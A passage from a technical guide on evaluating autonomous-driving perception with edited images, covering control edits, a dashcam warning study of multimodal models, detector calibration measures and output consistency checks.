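| No-change edit | 20 | 10% | +4 points |
| Rain | 50 | 25% | +15 points |

A quarter of the 20-point increase between the first and last rows appears without any rain, so comparing only those two rows would lead the engineer to attribute too much of the increase to rain.

The three parts always add up to the total because the results for the intermediate versions cancel out, so the sum is no evidence that each part measures what it is named for. For example, a no-change edit may alter far fewer pixels than the real edit. It then underestimates the editor effect, and the rest of that effect is counted in the content effect.

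Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues (2023) ran into this problem with image classifiers in *LANCE*. ResNet-50 correctly classified 79.9% of the original photographs and the same share of versions that the editor had reconstructed without other changes. Its accuracy fell to 74.0% on images with a changed background, subject or style. Three other classifiers lost at most 0.4 points on the reconstructions and 4.2 to 8.0 points on the edited images. The researchers concluded that the image generator did not cause the larger drops.

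But the reconstructions were also much closer to the originals. Their FID, a standard measure of the distance between two sets of images, was 13.6, compared with 55.4 for the targeted edits. Some of the edits' distance comes from the intended change, but the editor also had to generate more new content. Edits that replaced random words in the image descriptions are a better comparison, because their FID was 51.6. ResNet-50 lost only 1.0 point on these, so the amount of editing explains little of its 5.8-point drop on the targeted edits. CLIP, another classifier, lost 6.1 points on the random edits and 8.0 on the targeted ones. This may be because almost any change of content lowers CLIP's score, or because heavy editing does, and the reconstructions can't distinguish these explanations.

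The effects can also depend on each other. A slight blur from the editor may be harmless in dry weather but hide a pedestrian in rain. The no-change edit measures the blur only in dry weather, so the calculation attributes the extra misses to the rain.

Some measures are meaningless in the source image, such as whether the planned path hits a pedestrian added by the edit. Theodoridis and colleagues therefore used the edited scene to score both the plan the driving model made from the source image and the plan it made after seeing the pedestrian. If the vehicle was already going to stop at a junction before reaching the pedestrian, both plans are safe and the model gets no credit for reacting. The researchers also counted how often the plan hardly changed. For one model, AutoVLA, adding a crossing pedestrian shifted the path by less than 5 cm on average in 34.9% of the pairs. When the total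 change is that small, the editor effect is probably small too, unless it cancels the content effect.

### Warnings on 207 dashcam clips

*Same Clip, Different Moment* (2026) applied re-encoding, no-change edits and recolouring to footage of real accidents. It tested six multimodal models, general-purpose AI models that accept images as well as text. Each model saw 31 frames covering five seconds, decided whether to issue a safety warning at the last frame, and rated the risk on a five-step scale from none to critical. The models issued warnings rather than drawing boxes around objects, so the results don't show how often a detector would miss a pedestrian.

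To decide which road user to remove, the researchers used an automatic rule that chose one from the accident description and the bounding boxes that came with the footage. A separate AI model, which was not given the rule's choice, picked the road user without whom the accident would not have happened. The researchers kept the 207 clips on which the rule and the model agreed and prepared five versions of each: the original, a re-encoded copy, a no-change edit, a version with the road user recoloured blue or yellow, and a version with the road user removed. The edited footage ends half a second before the accident, so no version shows the impact.

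Editing a video can shift its timing slightly. If the removal version lagged behind the original, it would show an earlier, less dangerous moment, and warnings would drop because of the timing rather than the removal. The researchers therefore matched each edited frame to the original frame with the most similar background, and 97.7% of the edited frames were within one original frame of the right time. On the 52 clips with the closest timing, removal lowered warning rates by 15.4 to 59.6 percentage points, close to the results for all 207 clips.

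The no-change edit was a weak control for removal because it changed far fewer pixels inside the box around the road user. It noticeably changed a median of 11% of them, compared with 45% for recolouring and 44% for removal. Outside the box, all three edits changed 6% or 7%. The researchers therefore measured the effect of removal against recolouring, which changed a similar number of pixels but left the danger in place.

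The table shows the percentage-point changes in warning rates half a second before the accident. The total is the difference between the removal version and the original.

| Model | Re-encoding | Recolouring | Removal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −1.9 | +1.0 | −48.8 | −50 |
| GPT-6 Astra | +0.5 | −1.9 | −62.3 | −64 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | +4.3 | −1.4 | −55.1 | −52 |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | +2.9 | −2.9 | −43.0 | −43 |
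| GLM-5.3-Flash | +3.4 | 0.0 | −32.4 | −29 |
| Nemotron-3.5-Super-VL | +5.8 | +0.5 | −16.4 | −10 |

The no-change edit also had little effect, changing warning rates by −3.9 to +1.9 points relative to the re-encoded version. All the control effects are small enough to be due to chance. Removal lowered every model's warning rate by far more than chance would explain, and nearly all the changes were from a warning to no warning. For GPT-6 Astra, 132 clips lost a warning and 3 gained one.

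For GPT-6 Astra, comparing the removal version directly with the original would have given almost the same result. For Nemotron, that comparison would have given 10 points instead of 16.4, mainly because the model warned more often on the re-encoded clips. That increase may be due to chance, but it shows why controls matter most when the effect is small.

Removing the road user also lowered warning rates more as the hazard developed. The reduction was 4 to 19 points one second before the start of the hazard, as marked by annotators, and 12 to 47 points half a second after it. This is consistent with a reaction to the hazard, but the road user often takes up more of the picture by then, so the editor has more to change.

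All the control versions still contain the dangerous road user, so they can't show how the models react to editing traces on a road without one. A badly filled background might itself trigger warnings, but there is little sign of this. With the dangerous road user removed, five of the six models gave warnings at nearly the same rate as on the original footage one second before the hazard began, with differences of less than four percentage points. Claude Opus 5.5 warned less often after the removal, on 42.9% of the clips compared with 55.4%. Removing a car of similar size that was uninvolved in the accident would be a more direct test.

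### An audit of 100 removals

The researchers then checked whether the editor had removed the road user. For 100 randomly chosen clips, two people compared every frame of the removal version with the original, without knowing how the models had responded. They agreed in 96 cases on whether the road user was gone, and one of the researchers settled the rest. The editor had succeeded in 81 clips. In the other 19, the road user was still visible or the editor had replaced it with something else.

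The results for GPT-6 Astra show how much this matters.

| Result of the edit | Clips | Warnings on recoloured version | Warnings on removal version | Drop in warning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road user gone | 81 | 72 | 10 | 76.5 points |
| Road user still there or replaced | 19 | 12 | 13 | −5.3 points |
| All | 100 | 84 | 23 | 61.0 points |

The negative number means that the model gave one more warning after the failed removals than on the recoloured versions. The overall figure is the average of the two groups, weighted by their size:

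0.81 × 76.5 + 0.19 × (−5.3) = 61.0

Failed edits leave the car in the scene, so they dilute the overall effect. If an audit shows that about 81% of the edits worked, and failed edits have no effect, dividing the overall figure by 0.81 gives a rough correction. Here the result is 75.3 points, close to the measured 76.5. The audited clips must be a random sample, because inspecting only surprising results gives the wrong success rate. The corrected figure also applies only to the kinds of scene the editor can handle. If the editor fails mostly on large vehicles close to the camera, the successful edits include too few of them.

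Failed removals also serve as a negative control, a case in which the effect should be absent if the explanation is right. The editor processed these clips with the same instruction, but the danger stayed in view. If editing traces were suppressing the warnings, the warnings should have dropped here too, but they did not drop clearly for any of the six models.

With only 19 clips, this control can rule out a large editor effect more easily than a small one. For GPT-6 Astra, the uncertainty runs from −15.8 to 0 points, so editing traces are a poor explanation for a drop of 76.5 points. For GLM-5.3-Flash, it runs from −42.1 to +10.5, so a moderate effect is still possible. The editor may also have changed fewer pixels in the clips where it failed, which would make them a weaker control.

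In 33 of the 81 successful removals, the editor also altered other parts of the scene, usually by deleting other road users. These extra deletions could make a scene look safer, but they don't explain GPT-6 Astra's result, because its warning rate fell by 77.1 points on the 48 clips where the rest of the scene was intact. The division between intact and altered scenes is less certain than the success rate, because the two people agreed on it in only 71% of cases.

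### What remains after a removal

Removing a road user from a clip doesn't change how everyone else reacted to it. In one clip, the camera car approaches a slower car on a curving ramp and swerves. The editor erased the slower car cleanly, but the swerve is still in the recording, with no visible reason for it.

The researchers showed the 100 removal clips to a person who had not seen the originals, to find out whether such traces justify a warning. The observer warned on 13 of the 19 failed removals and on 6 of the 81 successful ones. Four of those six warnings were about the camera car's own movement, for example when it seemed to be heading for a sign or a kerb. The observer never mentioned an editing artefact.

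A model that warns after a successful removal may therefore be reacting reasonably to something left in the scene, but this explains only a few of the remaining warnings. Claude Opus 5.5 warned on 25 of the 81 clips and GLM-5.3-Flash on 31, and the observer agreed with only 3 and 2 of these warnings, respectively. Both models also often warned before any hazard had appeared, so they are probably too sensitive in general. However, one observer's judgment is weak evidence that any single warning was false.

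Still images can contain similar traces. If the editor removes a pedestrian but leaves the shadow or the reflection on a wet road, a detector may still report a person. Including the shadow in the edited region usually helps. Adding an object causes the opposite problem, because nobody in the recording reacts to it. For example, the cars ahead don't brake for an added pedestrian who steps onto the road. This has little effect on a detector that processes one image at a time, but a model that uses several frames may treat the other drivers' behaviour as evidence that the road is clear.

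### Can realistic editing replace controls?

In *What Do They See?*, Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026) built Counter-nuScenes from 210 street scenes in the nuScenes dataset, using inpainting to make 3,062 images with one object removed from each. They measured how far each removal shifted the path planned by the driving model Alpamayo 1. They argue that photorealistic inpainting keeps the images closer to the model's training data than blurring an object or covering it with a black box would, so changes in the path should reflect the missing object and not rendering artefacts.

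Inpainting is plausibly better than a black box, but an inpainted image can still contain traces that affect a model. Panda and colleagues report neither a no-change edit nor a measurement of how far their images are from the training data. Removals also need checking, because in the audit of the dashcam clips the editor left the road user in place or altered something else in 52 of 100 clips. That editor was different from the one Panda and colleagues used, and it had the harder job of editing video.

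The researchers' one internal measurement compares the model's image encoder output for the removed object's region before and after the edit. They used 1 minus the cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. The result was about minus one ten-millionth, which they interpret as a sign that the inpainted region is more consistent than the original. But cosine similarity can't exceed 1, so the true value can't be negative. A number this small is typical of rounding error in ordinary computer arithmetic. It suggests that the two lists were practically identical, which would be strange if a car had really disappeared from that region, and it isn't evidence that the edit is realistic.

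The researchers also blacked out every camera except the front one and gave the model a single still image. They did this for both the source and the edited version, so it doesn't by itself create a difference between them. But even a perfect edit would not have made the complete input resemble normal driving.

Some of the results are hard to attribute to editing. Removing a traffic light shifted the path by an average of 0.48 metres, compared with 0.35 metres for a car, even though traffic lights are small. Other results could be due to either the missing object or the editing. The most influential object in each scene covered an average of 38,706 pixels, and the second most influential covered 13,932. Large objects may have more influence on the model, but removing them also requires the editor to generate more of the image. Recolouring the same objects would help to separate the two effects.

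The measure used for Counter-nuScenes makes the three-part sum harder to apply, because distances between paths can't simply be added. Suppose the editor shifts the end of the path 0.3 metres to the left and the missing object shifts it 0.4 metres to the right. The end of the path is then only 0.1 metres from its original position, although the two distances add up to 0.7 metres. An engineer should first subtract the positions, giving left and right opposite signs, and only then calculate distances.

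### Repeated runs and the number of scenes

Many driving models and multimodal models use random numbers, so their output can change even when the image does not. Panda and colleagues ran Alpamayo 1 with three random seeds, which determine the random choices, and ranked the objects in each scene by their influence. Only 5.7% of objects kept the same rank across seeds, and 39.7% of those in the top three stayed there. The researchers conclude that the model rarely relies on a single object, but random variation could produce the same instability. They also found that removing an object brought the model's best path closer to the human driver's in 49.3% of cases, about as expected if many of the changes were random.

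A simple control is to run the model on the source image with several seeds and measure how far the path moves. If it typically moves 0.3 metres, a shift of 0.35 metres after a removal is weak evidence that the removal had an effect. The edit also needs repeating, because most generative editors produce a different image each time. If a detector misses a pedestrian in only one of five versions made with the same instruction, the miss probably depends on a detail of that version.

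The dashcam study measured this variation by asking the models twice about each of 801 sequences. It reports the agreement between the two answers as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. GPT-6 Astra reached 0.93 and Nemotron only 0.51. If Nemotron stops warning after one clip is edited, the change may just be its usual inconsistency. An average over 207 clips is much more reliable.

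The researchers used the bootstrap to estimate how reliable their measurements of the removal effect were. They drew 207 clips at random from their 207, allowing repeats, and calculated the removal effect for this new set. They repeated this 2,000 times and took the range containing the middle 95% of the results. For GPT-6 Astra's drop of 62.3 points, the range was 55.1 to 69.6.

When the computer draws a clip for resampling, it must include all versions of that clip. Some clips lead almost any model to warn and others don't, and comparing versions of the same clip removes this variation. GPT-6 Astra's re-encoding effect of 0.5 points has a range of −1.9 to 2.9. If the researchers had compared 207 original clips with re-encoded copies of 207 different clips, the range would have extended about 7 points in each direction.

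Keeping versions together also prevents false precision. If an engineer makes twelve versions of each of 200 scenes, the 2,400 images are not independent tests, since a dark street is dark in all twelve versions. In the extreme case where all versions of a scene give the same result, the true uncertainty is about 3.5 times what a calculation that treats the images as independent would give. Scenes from the same drive can share weather, camera settings and road users, so drawing whole drives is safer than drawing single scenes.

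Small samples can make a difference look more certain than it is. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) inpainted hazards such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 driving scenes. They report that their planner responded appropriately, in both its stated reasoning and its path, 1.6 times as often as an existing model. The rates were 7.6% and 4.6%, or about five scenes and three. If the two sets of results were independent, the 95% range for the 3-point difference would be roughly −5 to +11 points.

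The rates may be low because the models handle rare hazards poorly, or because they do not recognise hazards drawn by an image generator. Foutter and colleagues describe no control edit that would separate these possibilities. They call the results a directional signal, because none of the models had seen AI-generated images in training. A control could place the same fires and cyclists well away from the vehicle's path and ask the models to describe what they see. This would show whether the models recognise these objects at all.

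## Reading detector confidence on edited images

A count of misses doesn't show how close each score was to the threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, a pedestrian whose score falls from 0.95 to 0.55 still counts as found, while a tiny drop near the threshold can cause a miss. Engineers can keep this information by recording the confidence scores. But several processing steps affect a score, and the same score can mean different things on real and edited images.

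### From raw output to reported box

A detector evaluates many candidate boxes in every image. Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026), in *Query2Uncertainty*, used two driving detectors that each consider 900 candidates at a time. For each candidate and class, the network calculates a raw number, *z*. Many detectors convert it into the confidence score with the sigmoid function:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*z*))

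This curve is steep in the middle and flat at both ends. If an edit lowers *z* by 1.5, a score of 0.98 falls only to 0.92, but a score of 0.82 falls to 0.50. A small drop from a very high score can therefore reflect a large change in *z*.

Most detectors propose several overlapping boxes for the same object, and a step called non-maximum suppression removes the duplicates. As *Do We Still Need Non-Maximum Suppression?* (Gilg, Teepe and colleagues, 2023) describes, the software keeps the box with the highest score and deletes every other box of that class whose IoU with it reaches a set limit. It repeats this with the highest-scoring remaining box until none are left. A gentler version, soft-NMS, lowers the scores of overlapping boxes by multiplying them by e^(−IoU²/σ), where σ is a setting. With σ = 0.5 and an IoU of 0.6, a score of 0.80 becomes 0.39. Some detectors learn to produce one box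 per object and skip this step.

Duplicate removal can cause a miss even when the edit leaves the missed object's score unchanged. For example, a detector might give a real pedestrian a score of 0.80 and a second pedestrian, rendered beside the first, a score of 0.90. If the two boxes have an IoU of 0.6 and the limit is 0.5, the software deletes the real pedestrian's box as a duplicate.

An edit can also change which box the detector keeps after duplicate removal. If the edit lowers the best-fitting box's score from 0.82 to 0.70, a looser box with a score of 0.74 may replace it. If the looser box overlaps the true box by less than 0.5, the test records a miss and a false detection, even though the detector also proposed a good box. Engineers can spot this if they save the candidate boxes from before duplicate removal.

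Even changes that people can't see may alter a detector's final list of objects. In *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2020) ran the detector YOLOv4 on a street photograph with and without invisible noise. With the noise, it mistook a sign for a traffic light but also found a car that it had missed in the original.

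### When a score is a probability

A detector is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right. Of 100 detections with a score of 0.8, about 80 should be correct. Whether a detection counts as correct depends on how much it must overlap the true box, measured as intersection over union (IoU). Schwaiger, Henne and colleagues (2021), in *From Black-box to White-box*, tested the RetinaNet detector on people in everyday photographs. Its calibration error rose from 16.2 to 31.7 percentage points when they raised the required IoU from 0.5 to 0.75.

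The usual measure is the detection expected calibration error, or D-ECE, which *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (2020) introduced. Engineers sort the detections into bins by score and compare each bin's average score with its precision, the share of its detections that are correct:

D-ECE = Σ (*n*ⱼ ÷ *N*) × |average scoreⱼ − precisionⱼ|

Here *n*ⱼ is the number of detections in bin *j*, and *N* is the total number of detections. The sum runs over all bins.

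D-ECE ignores how well a correct box fits. Oksuz, Joy and Dokania (2023), in *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration*, introduced a localisation-aware version, LaECE, that takes the fit into account. For one class, the formula is:

LaECE = Σ (*n*ⱼ ÷ *N*) × |average scoreⱼ − precisionⱼ × average IoUⱼ|

The average IoU covers only the correct boxes in the bin, and the final figure is the mean over all classes.

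An invented example shows how far apart the two measures can be. A detector produces 100 boxes around cyclists:

| Boxes | Average score | Precision | Average IoU of correct boxes | Gap for D-ECE | Gap for LaECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 40 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.18 |

The D-ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.00 = 0.06, or 6 points. The LaECE is 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.18 = 0.25, or 25 points. The detector's scores nearly match how often its boxes are correct, but they are much too high as a measure of how well the boxes fit. A D-ECE from one test is therefore not comparable with a LaECE from another.

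Calibrated scores let engineers derive a threshold from the cost of mistakes, as Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) propose in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*. Let λ be the number of false detections that the engineers would accept to avoid one miss. Keeping a box that has probability *p* of being right brings an expected benefit of λ*p* and an expected cost of 1 − *p*. It is worth keeping if

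*p* ≥ 1 ÷ (1 + λ)

With λ = 9, the threshold is 0.1, which works only if about 10% of boxes scored 0.1 are correct.

Duplicate removal can spoil calibration. Schwaiger and colleagues found that another detector, Faster R-CNN, had reasonably calibrated scores before this step and was highly overconfident after it. The step cut the number of boxes from 37,355 to 4,496. A plausible reason is that the detector draws many overlapping boxes around a clearly visible person, and all of them count as correct, so removing duplicates deletes more correct boxes than false ones. The detectors were also overconfident when the researchers calibrated the scores before removing duplicates. It is safer to measure calibration on the boxes that the vehicle will use.

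### Good calibration can hide missed objects

D-ECE and LaECE cover only the boxes a detector reports, so a completely missed pedestrian has no effect on either. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) lists this as a weakness of LaECE.

In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from the BDD100K dataset and tested them on real fog, rain, snow and night images from the ACDC dataset. The table gives the detectors' calibration error in percentage points, calculated the same way as D-ECE.

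| Detector | Calibration error, clear | Calibration error, night | Loss of average precision at night |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 1.6 | 1.4 | 57.5% |
| YOLOv8m | 2.0 | 1.4 | 52.8% |
| YOLO11m | 2.1 | 1.4 | 53.6% |
| Faster R-CNN | 20.2 | 25.6 | 50.4% |
| DETR | 43.8 | 57.9 | 62.9% |

The three YOLO detectors lost more than half their average precision at night, while their calibration error fell slightly. YOLO11m's results for people help explain this. At night it missed more people, finding 36% of them compared with 55% in the clear images, but its "person" detections were correct about as often (74% compared with 75%).

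Low-scoring boxes can also make calibration look better than it is. A detector may produce thousands of false detections with scores near 0.01, and each adds almost nothing to the calibration error. Schwaiger and colleagues discarded boxes with scores below 0.3 for this reason. If a test keeps such boxes, a calibration error of 1% or 2% is weak evidence that the higher scores are calibrated. In Mahin and colleagues' test, the clear and night images come from different datasets, so darkness may not explain all of the lost precision.

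After training, engineers can correct scores with a calibrator, a function that maps each score to a more accurate one. Platt scaling multiplies *z* by one number and adds another before applying the sigmoid. Isotonic regression fits a rising curve to the observed results. Neither method reorders the scores within a class, though it may create ties, so neither can make a detector better at telling pedestrians from background.

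Calibrators can lose much of their benefit when the images change. Beemelmanns and colleagues fitted them on ordinary nuScenes driving data and tested them on data with ten kinds of artificial corruption, each at three levels of severity. They averaged the D-ECE over twelve thresholds from 0.05 to 0.60.

| Detector and calibrator | D-ECE, ordinary data | D-ECE, corrupted data |
|---|---|---|
| Camera, none | 8.6 | 13.0 |
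| Camera, one curve for all classes | 7.5 | 12.0 |
| Camera, one curve per class | 3.0 | 7.4 |
| Laser scanner, none | 15.5 | 22.5 |
| Laser scanner, one curve per class | 1.9 | 7.1 |

On corrupted data, a single calibration curve for all classes comes close to the uncalibrated detector, but it didn't help much on ordinary data either. The researchers conclude the same about the standard calibrators in general. With separate curves, however, the camera detector's error was still 43% below the uncalibrated level, even though it more than doubled under corruption. The researchers' own method, which also considers how closely a candidate's internal features resemble those of correctly detected training objects, lowered the camera detector's error on corrupted data only slightly further, to 7.2.

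Calibration also depends on the type of change. In *On Calibration of Object Detectors*, Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues (2024) tested a detector on Cityscapes street images and on copies with synthetic fog or general corruptions. They used a stricter variant of LaECE that gives credit for any overlap with the true box. With isotonic regression, the error was 9.0 points on the original images, 10.0 in fog and 16.4 under corruption. The detector's accuracy still fell considerably in the fog, so here again stable calibration did not mean that detection was stable.

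These test sets apply a formula to the whole image, so they are weak evidence about generative edits, which may leave most of the street unchanged but produce one strange-looking cyclist.

A threshold that suits clear weather can also be wrong in other conditions. Taylor and colleagues chose thresholds meant to keep the average share of missed objects at 20% or below. A threshold set on clear days left 28% to 36% of objects undetected at night. Separate night thresholds brought misses back to 20%, but with 43 to 117 false detections per image. The method assumes that new images resemble those used to choose the threshold, so a threshold chosen on edited fog images may leave more than 20% of objects undetected in real fog.

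### When an existing object's score falls

An engineer can compare the score of an object that was already in the image before and after an edit elsewhere. *EditInspector* uses drops in this score to look for artefacts. Its software runs a detector called Detic on both versions of the image and checks every object that touches the edited region. If an object's score drops by more than 4%, the software reports an artefact. In one example, an edit meant to turn a stop sign into a lollipop also lowered the scores of a nearby truck and a small car.

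A second rule looks for objects that have disappeared although the new object doesn't cover them. Together, the two rules reached 64% balanced accuracy in identifying significant artefacts, compared with 65.7% for the general-purpose model GPT-4o. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of images with artefacts that the method flags and the share of images without them that it passes, so guessing gives 50%. Three people judged each of the 783 edits in the test. The edits were of general photographs, so the figure may not apply to driving scenes.

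A flag from a method this weak is not much evidence of a significant artefact. In the test set, 38% of the edits had significant artefacts. If the rules were right 64% of the time for both groups of images, they would flag 243 of 380 images with significant artefacts and 223 of 620 without them. Only about half of the flagged images would have a significant artefact.

The 4% rule can also count a weakness of the detector as a defect in the image. The truck's score may have fallen because the editor blurred the truck, or because the detector had used the stop sign as a clue that this was a road. The score alone can't show which. The engineer should first check whether the pixels inside the truck's box changed. If they did, restoring the original pixels there and rerunning the detector tests whether that change lowered the score. If they didn't, the detector is responding to something around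 the truck, which could be the missing sign or a badly drawn lollipop. Recolouring the sign would help show which of these it is.

### When the object is new

An inserted pedestrian has no score from before the edit, so the engineer should compare its score with those of real pedestrians of similar size, position and visibility. These factors affect both detection and calibration. For example, Schwaiger and colleagues found larger calibration errors near the edges of images, possibly because the frame cuts off some of the people there.

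The comparison group must come from the labels. If the engineer picks it from the detector's output, it leaves out the people the detector missed, and an ordinary inserted figure may then seem unusually hard to detect. For each labelled person, the engineer can record the highest-scoring box that overlaps the label sufficiently, or "no box" if there is none.

If the inserted figures have a median confidence score of 0.65 and similar real pedestrians have one of 0.80, the gap may come from the rendering or from where the software placed the figures. Mütze and colleagues found worse detection of inpainted objects than of real ones, so an engineer should expect such gaps. If the inserted figures score about the same as the real ones, obvious rendering problems are less likely, but artefacts that raise the score could still cancel out others that lower it.

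### When a confident detection is wrong

A detector may report a pedestrian with a score of 0.95 where the edited image shows only fog. The engineer should first check the same place in the source image, since the detector may have reported a pedestrian there before the edit, or there may be a real person whom nobody labelled. The edit may also have added something that looks like a person.

If the detection is new and wrong, it is a real error on that image, but a single case doesn't show that the scores are miscalibrated. Even a calibrated detector is wrong in 5% of the cases where its score is 0.95. The engineer has to count how often high-scoring detections are wrong. If 200 detections on edited images have an average score of 0.90 and only 150 are correct, precision is 75%, give or take about 6 points. That is well below 90%, so these scores are too high.

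Raising the confidence threshold is a poor way to remove wrong detections with high scores, because it removes correct detections with lower scores first. Those high scores also make confidence less useful as an alarm signal in a running vehicle.

### An invented example: a cyclist in fog

An engineer makes a no-change edit and a fog edit of a photograph of a cyclist. The detector gives the cyclist a score of 0.82 in the source, 0.79 after the no-change edit and 0.46 after the fog edit. The threshold is 0.5, so the detector misses the cyclist only in the fog.

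The same breakdown as before attributes 0.03 of the drop to the editor, including any re-encoding, and 0.33 to the fog edit's content. The editor's routine processing is therefore unlikely to explain most of the drop, if the no-change edit altered the image enough to be a fair control. The fog edit may also have smeared the cyclist's outline or made the fog so thick that nobody could see a cyclist there.

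Under *EditInspector*'s 4% rule, the no-change edit passes because the score falls by only 3 points, or 3.7%. The fog edit is far over the limit and would count as having an artefact. But realistic fog should also make a cyclist harder to detect, so the rule would not show whether the fog edit really has one.

The result also depends on the threshold:

| Threshold | Source (0.82) | No-change edit (0.79) | Fog edit (0.46) |
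|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Found | Found | Found |
| 0.5 | Found | Found | Missed |
| 0.8 | Found | Missed | Missed |
| 0.9 | Missed | Missed | Missed |

The scores are the same in every row, but the misses depend on the threshold. At 0.8, the detector already misses the cyclist after the no-change edit, so the engineer might wrongly blame the editor for the whole problem. At 0.4 or 0.9, the fog causes no new miss.

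Next, the engineer repeats both edits with five random seeds. The no-change versions score 0.79, 0.80, 0.77, 0.81 and 0.78. The fog versions score 0.46, 0.58, 0.41, 0.55 and 0.52. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector misses the cyclist in two of the five fog images. The highest fog score is 0.19 below the lowest no-change score, so the drop in confidence is repeatable for this photograph, while the miss depends on the seed and the threshold. Reporting only "one new miss" from the first seed would have left out the drop in confidence, which is the more reliable finding.

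If resources allow, the team should also retrain the detector with different seeds, because a single trained copy may have an unusual weakness. Mahin and colleagues used one training seed, so the small differences they found between detectors could be partly due to chance.

The engineer still needs photographs of other cyclists and streets, and needs to know how thick the added fog is. In *FogDrive* (2026), a detector trained on clear images lost between 19% and 61% of its average precision in synthetic fog, depending on the density. Mahin and colleagues' detectors lost at most 3% in real fog. The tests used different images and fog, so the gap doesn't prove that synthetic fog is too harsh, but it shows that the word "fog" is too vague to describe a test condition. Judging the fog by image quality isn't enough either. *FogDrive* also compared software methods for removing the fog, and their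 ranking by image quality differed from their ranking by detection results.

### What to report

For matched pairs, engineers should report the distribution of score changes, because very different sets of changes can have the same average. If the mean score of 100 cyclists falls by 0.05, every score may have fallen by 0.05, or 90 may be unchanged while 10 have fallen by 0.5. The second result suggests a specific problem worth investigating. A plot of edited score against source score shows the difference. Engineers should separately count objects that have no box in one of the images, since leaving them out would hide the worst failures.

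Engineers should report miss rates at several thresholds, including the one used in the vehicle, and should choose these thresholds before they see the results. Kuzucu and colleagues show that a single threshold can mislead: the calibration method Cal-DETR beat a simple alternative at the commonly used threshold of 0.3 but did worse at all other thresholds. Engineers should also report the number of false detections per image beside each miss rate, because a detector can miss fewer objects if it is allowed more false detections.

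Calibration should be measured separately on real and edited images, with the same minimum score for both, because pooling them can make errors cancel out. For example, a detector might produce 500 detections on real images and 500 on edited ones, all with scores close to 0.70. If 80% of the detections on real images and 60% of those on edited images are correct, pooled precision is 70% and the D-ECE is about zero, although the scores are off by 10 points in both groups. No-change edits are a useful third group. If calibration is already worse on them than on real images, the editor causes at least part of the problem.

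Splitting the data further, for example by box size and position, requires many more detections. When Schwaiger and colleagues divided their detections by score, position and size at once, they had to ignore 528 of 1,024 bins because each held fewer than eight detections. A few broad groups, such as near and distant pedestrians, are more practical for a small test set.

Engineers should test a calibrator fitted only on edited images on real images before using it to correct a vehicle's confidence scores. In Kuzucu and colleagues' tests on everyday photographs, a detector had a D-ECE of 12.8 points without calibration. A calibrator fitted on matching photographs reduced the error to 1.3, while the same kind of calibrator fitted on a different dataset raised it to 14.2.

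## Reading new check failures

A detector can give a wrong box a high confidence score, so engineers also use checks, which are rules that perception output should satisfy if it makes sense. For example, a pedestrian should not vanish for a single frame. Many checks need no labels, so a vehicle can also run them on the road. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, a survey (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024), lists looking for inconsistent output as one of three approaches to detecting perception failures during operation.

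With matched pairs, engineers look for new check failures, where a check passes on the source image and fails on the edited one.

### How engineers compute a check

Checks over time compare each frame with its neighbours. Let seen(*i*, *t*) mean that the detector reports object *i* in frame *t*. A simple flicker check is:

for every object *i* and frame *t*: seen(*i*, *t* − 1) and seen(*i*, *t* + 1) ⇒ seen(*i*, *t*)

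If the detector reports an object in the frames before and after, it must also report it in the frame between. Software first has to match each object's boxes across frames, and a matching mistake can make the check fail even if every box is right.

Another check over time concerns the object's class. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha et al., 2022) gives the example that a new object must receive a class within one second and then keep it. In a short sequence from the KITTI dataset, a detector broke this rule by reclassifying a cyclist as a pedestrian. The paper connects the rule to the fatal Uber crash in Tempe in 2018, in which the car's sensors detected the pedestrian, but the software did not classify the pedestrian consistently and so could not predict their path.

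Geometric checks test whether objects have possible sizes and positions. For a size rule, the software can estimate an object's real height from its box:

height in metres = box height in pixels × distance in metres ÷ focal length in pixels

With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a box 85 pixels tall around a pedestrian 20 metres away means the pedestrian is 1.7 metres tall. A rule might reject any pedestrian taller than 2.5 metres.

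Sensor checks compare the objects found by different sensors. This pseudocode counts objects that the LiDAR detector reports and the camera detector does not:

```
function missing_from_camera(lidar_boxes, camera_boxes):
    count = 0
    for each L in lidar_boxes:
        P = projection of L onto the camera image
        if P is outside the image:
            continue with the next box
        if no box in camera_boxes overlaps P:
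            count = count + 1
    return count
```

The check passes if the count is zero. To find objects that only the camera detector reports, the engineer needs a second loop in the other direction. A failure means at least one sensor's output is probably wrong, but it doesn't show which. The count is also worth keeping because a pass-or-fail comparison can miss new errors. If the count rises from one on the source image to three on the edited image, the check fails on both, so the comparison records no new failure.

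A check can also pass because the detector reports nothing. If it misses a pedestrian in every frame, there is no flicker or wrongly sized box to flag. A new pass therefore isn't necessarily an improvement.

### Model assertions

In *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*, Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020) wrote checks of this kind as programs of at most 60 lines. They tested them on traffic video, driving data, television news and heart recordings. Their flicker check allowed an object to appear or disappear at most once within a chosen time. Another check failed if three vehicle boxes overlapped heavily.

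The researchers inspected 50 randomly chosen failures of each check. In 88% to 100% of them, the model's output was wrong. The lowest figure was for a check for objects that appear only briefly, where the other six failures came from errors in the software that matched objects between frames. These samples are small, so a result of 88% is compatible with a true rate of about 76% to 94%, and 50 out of 50 is compatible with a true rate of 93%.

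Precision describes only the failures a check reports, so these figures don't show how many errors the checks missed. The figures also come from unedited recordings, and checks can fail on edited images for additional reasons.

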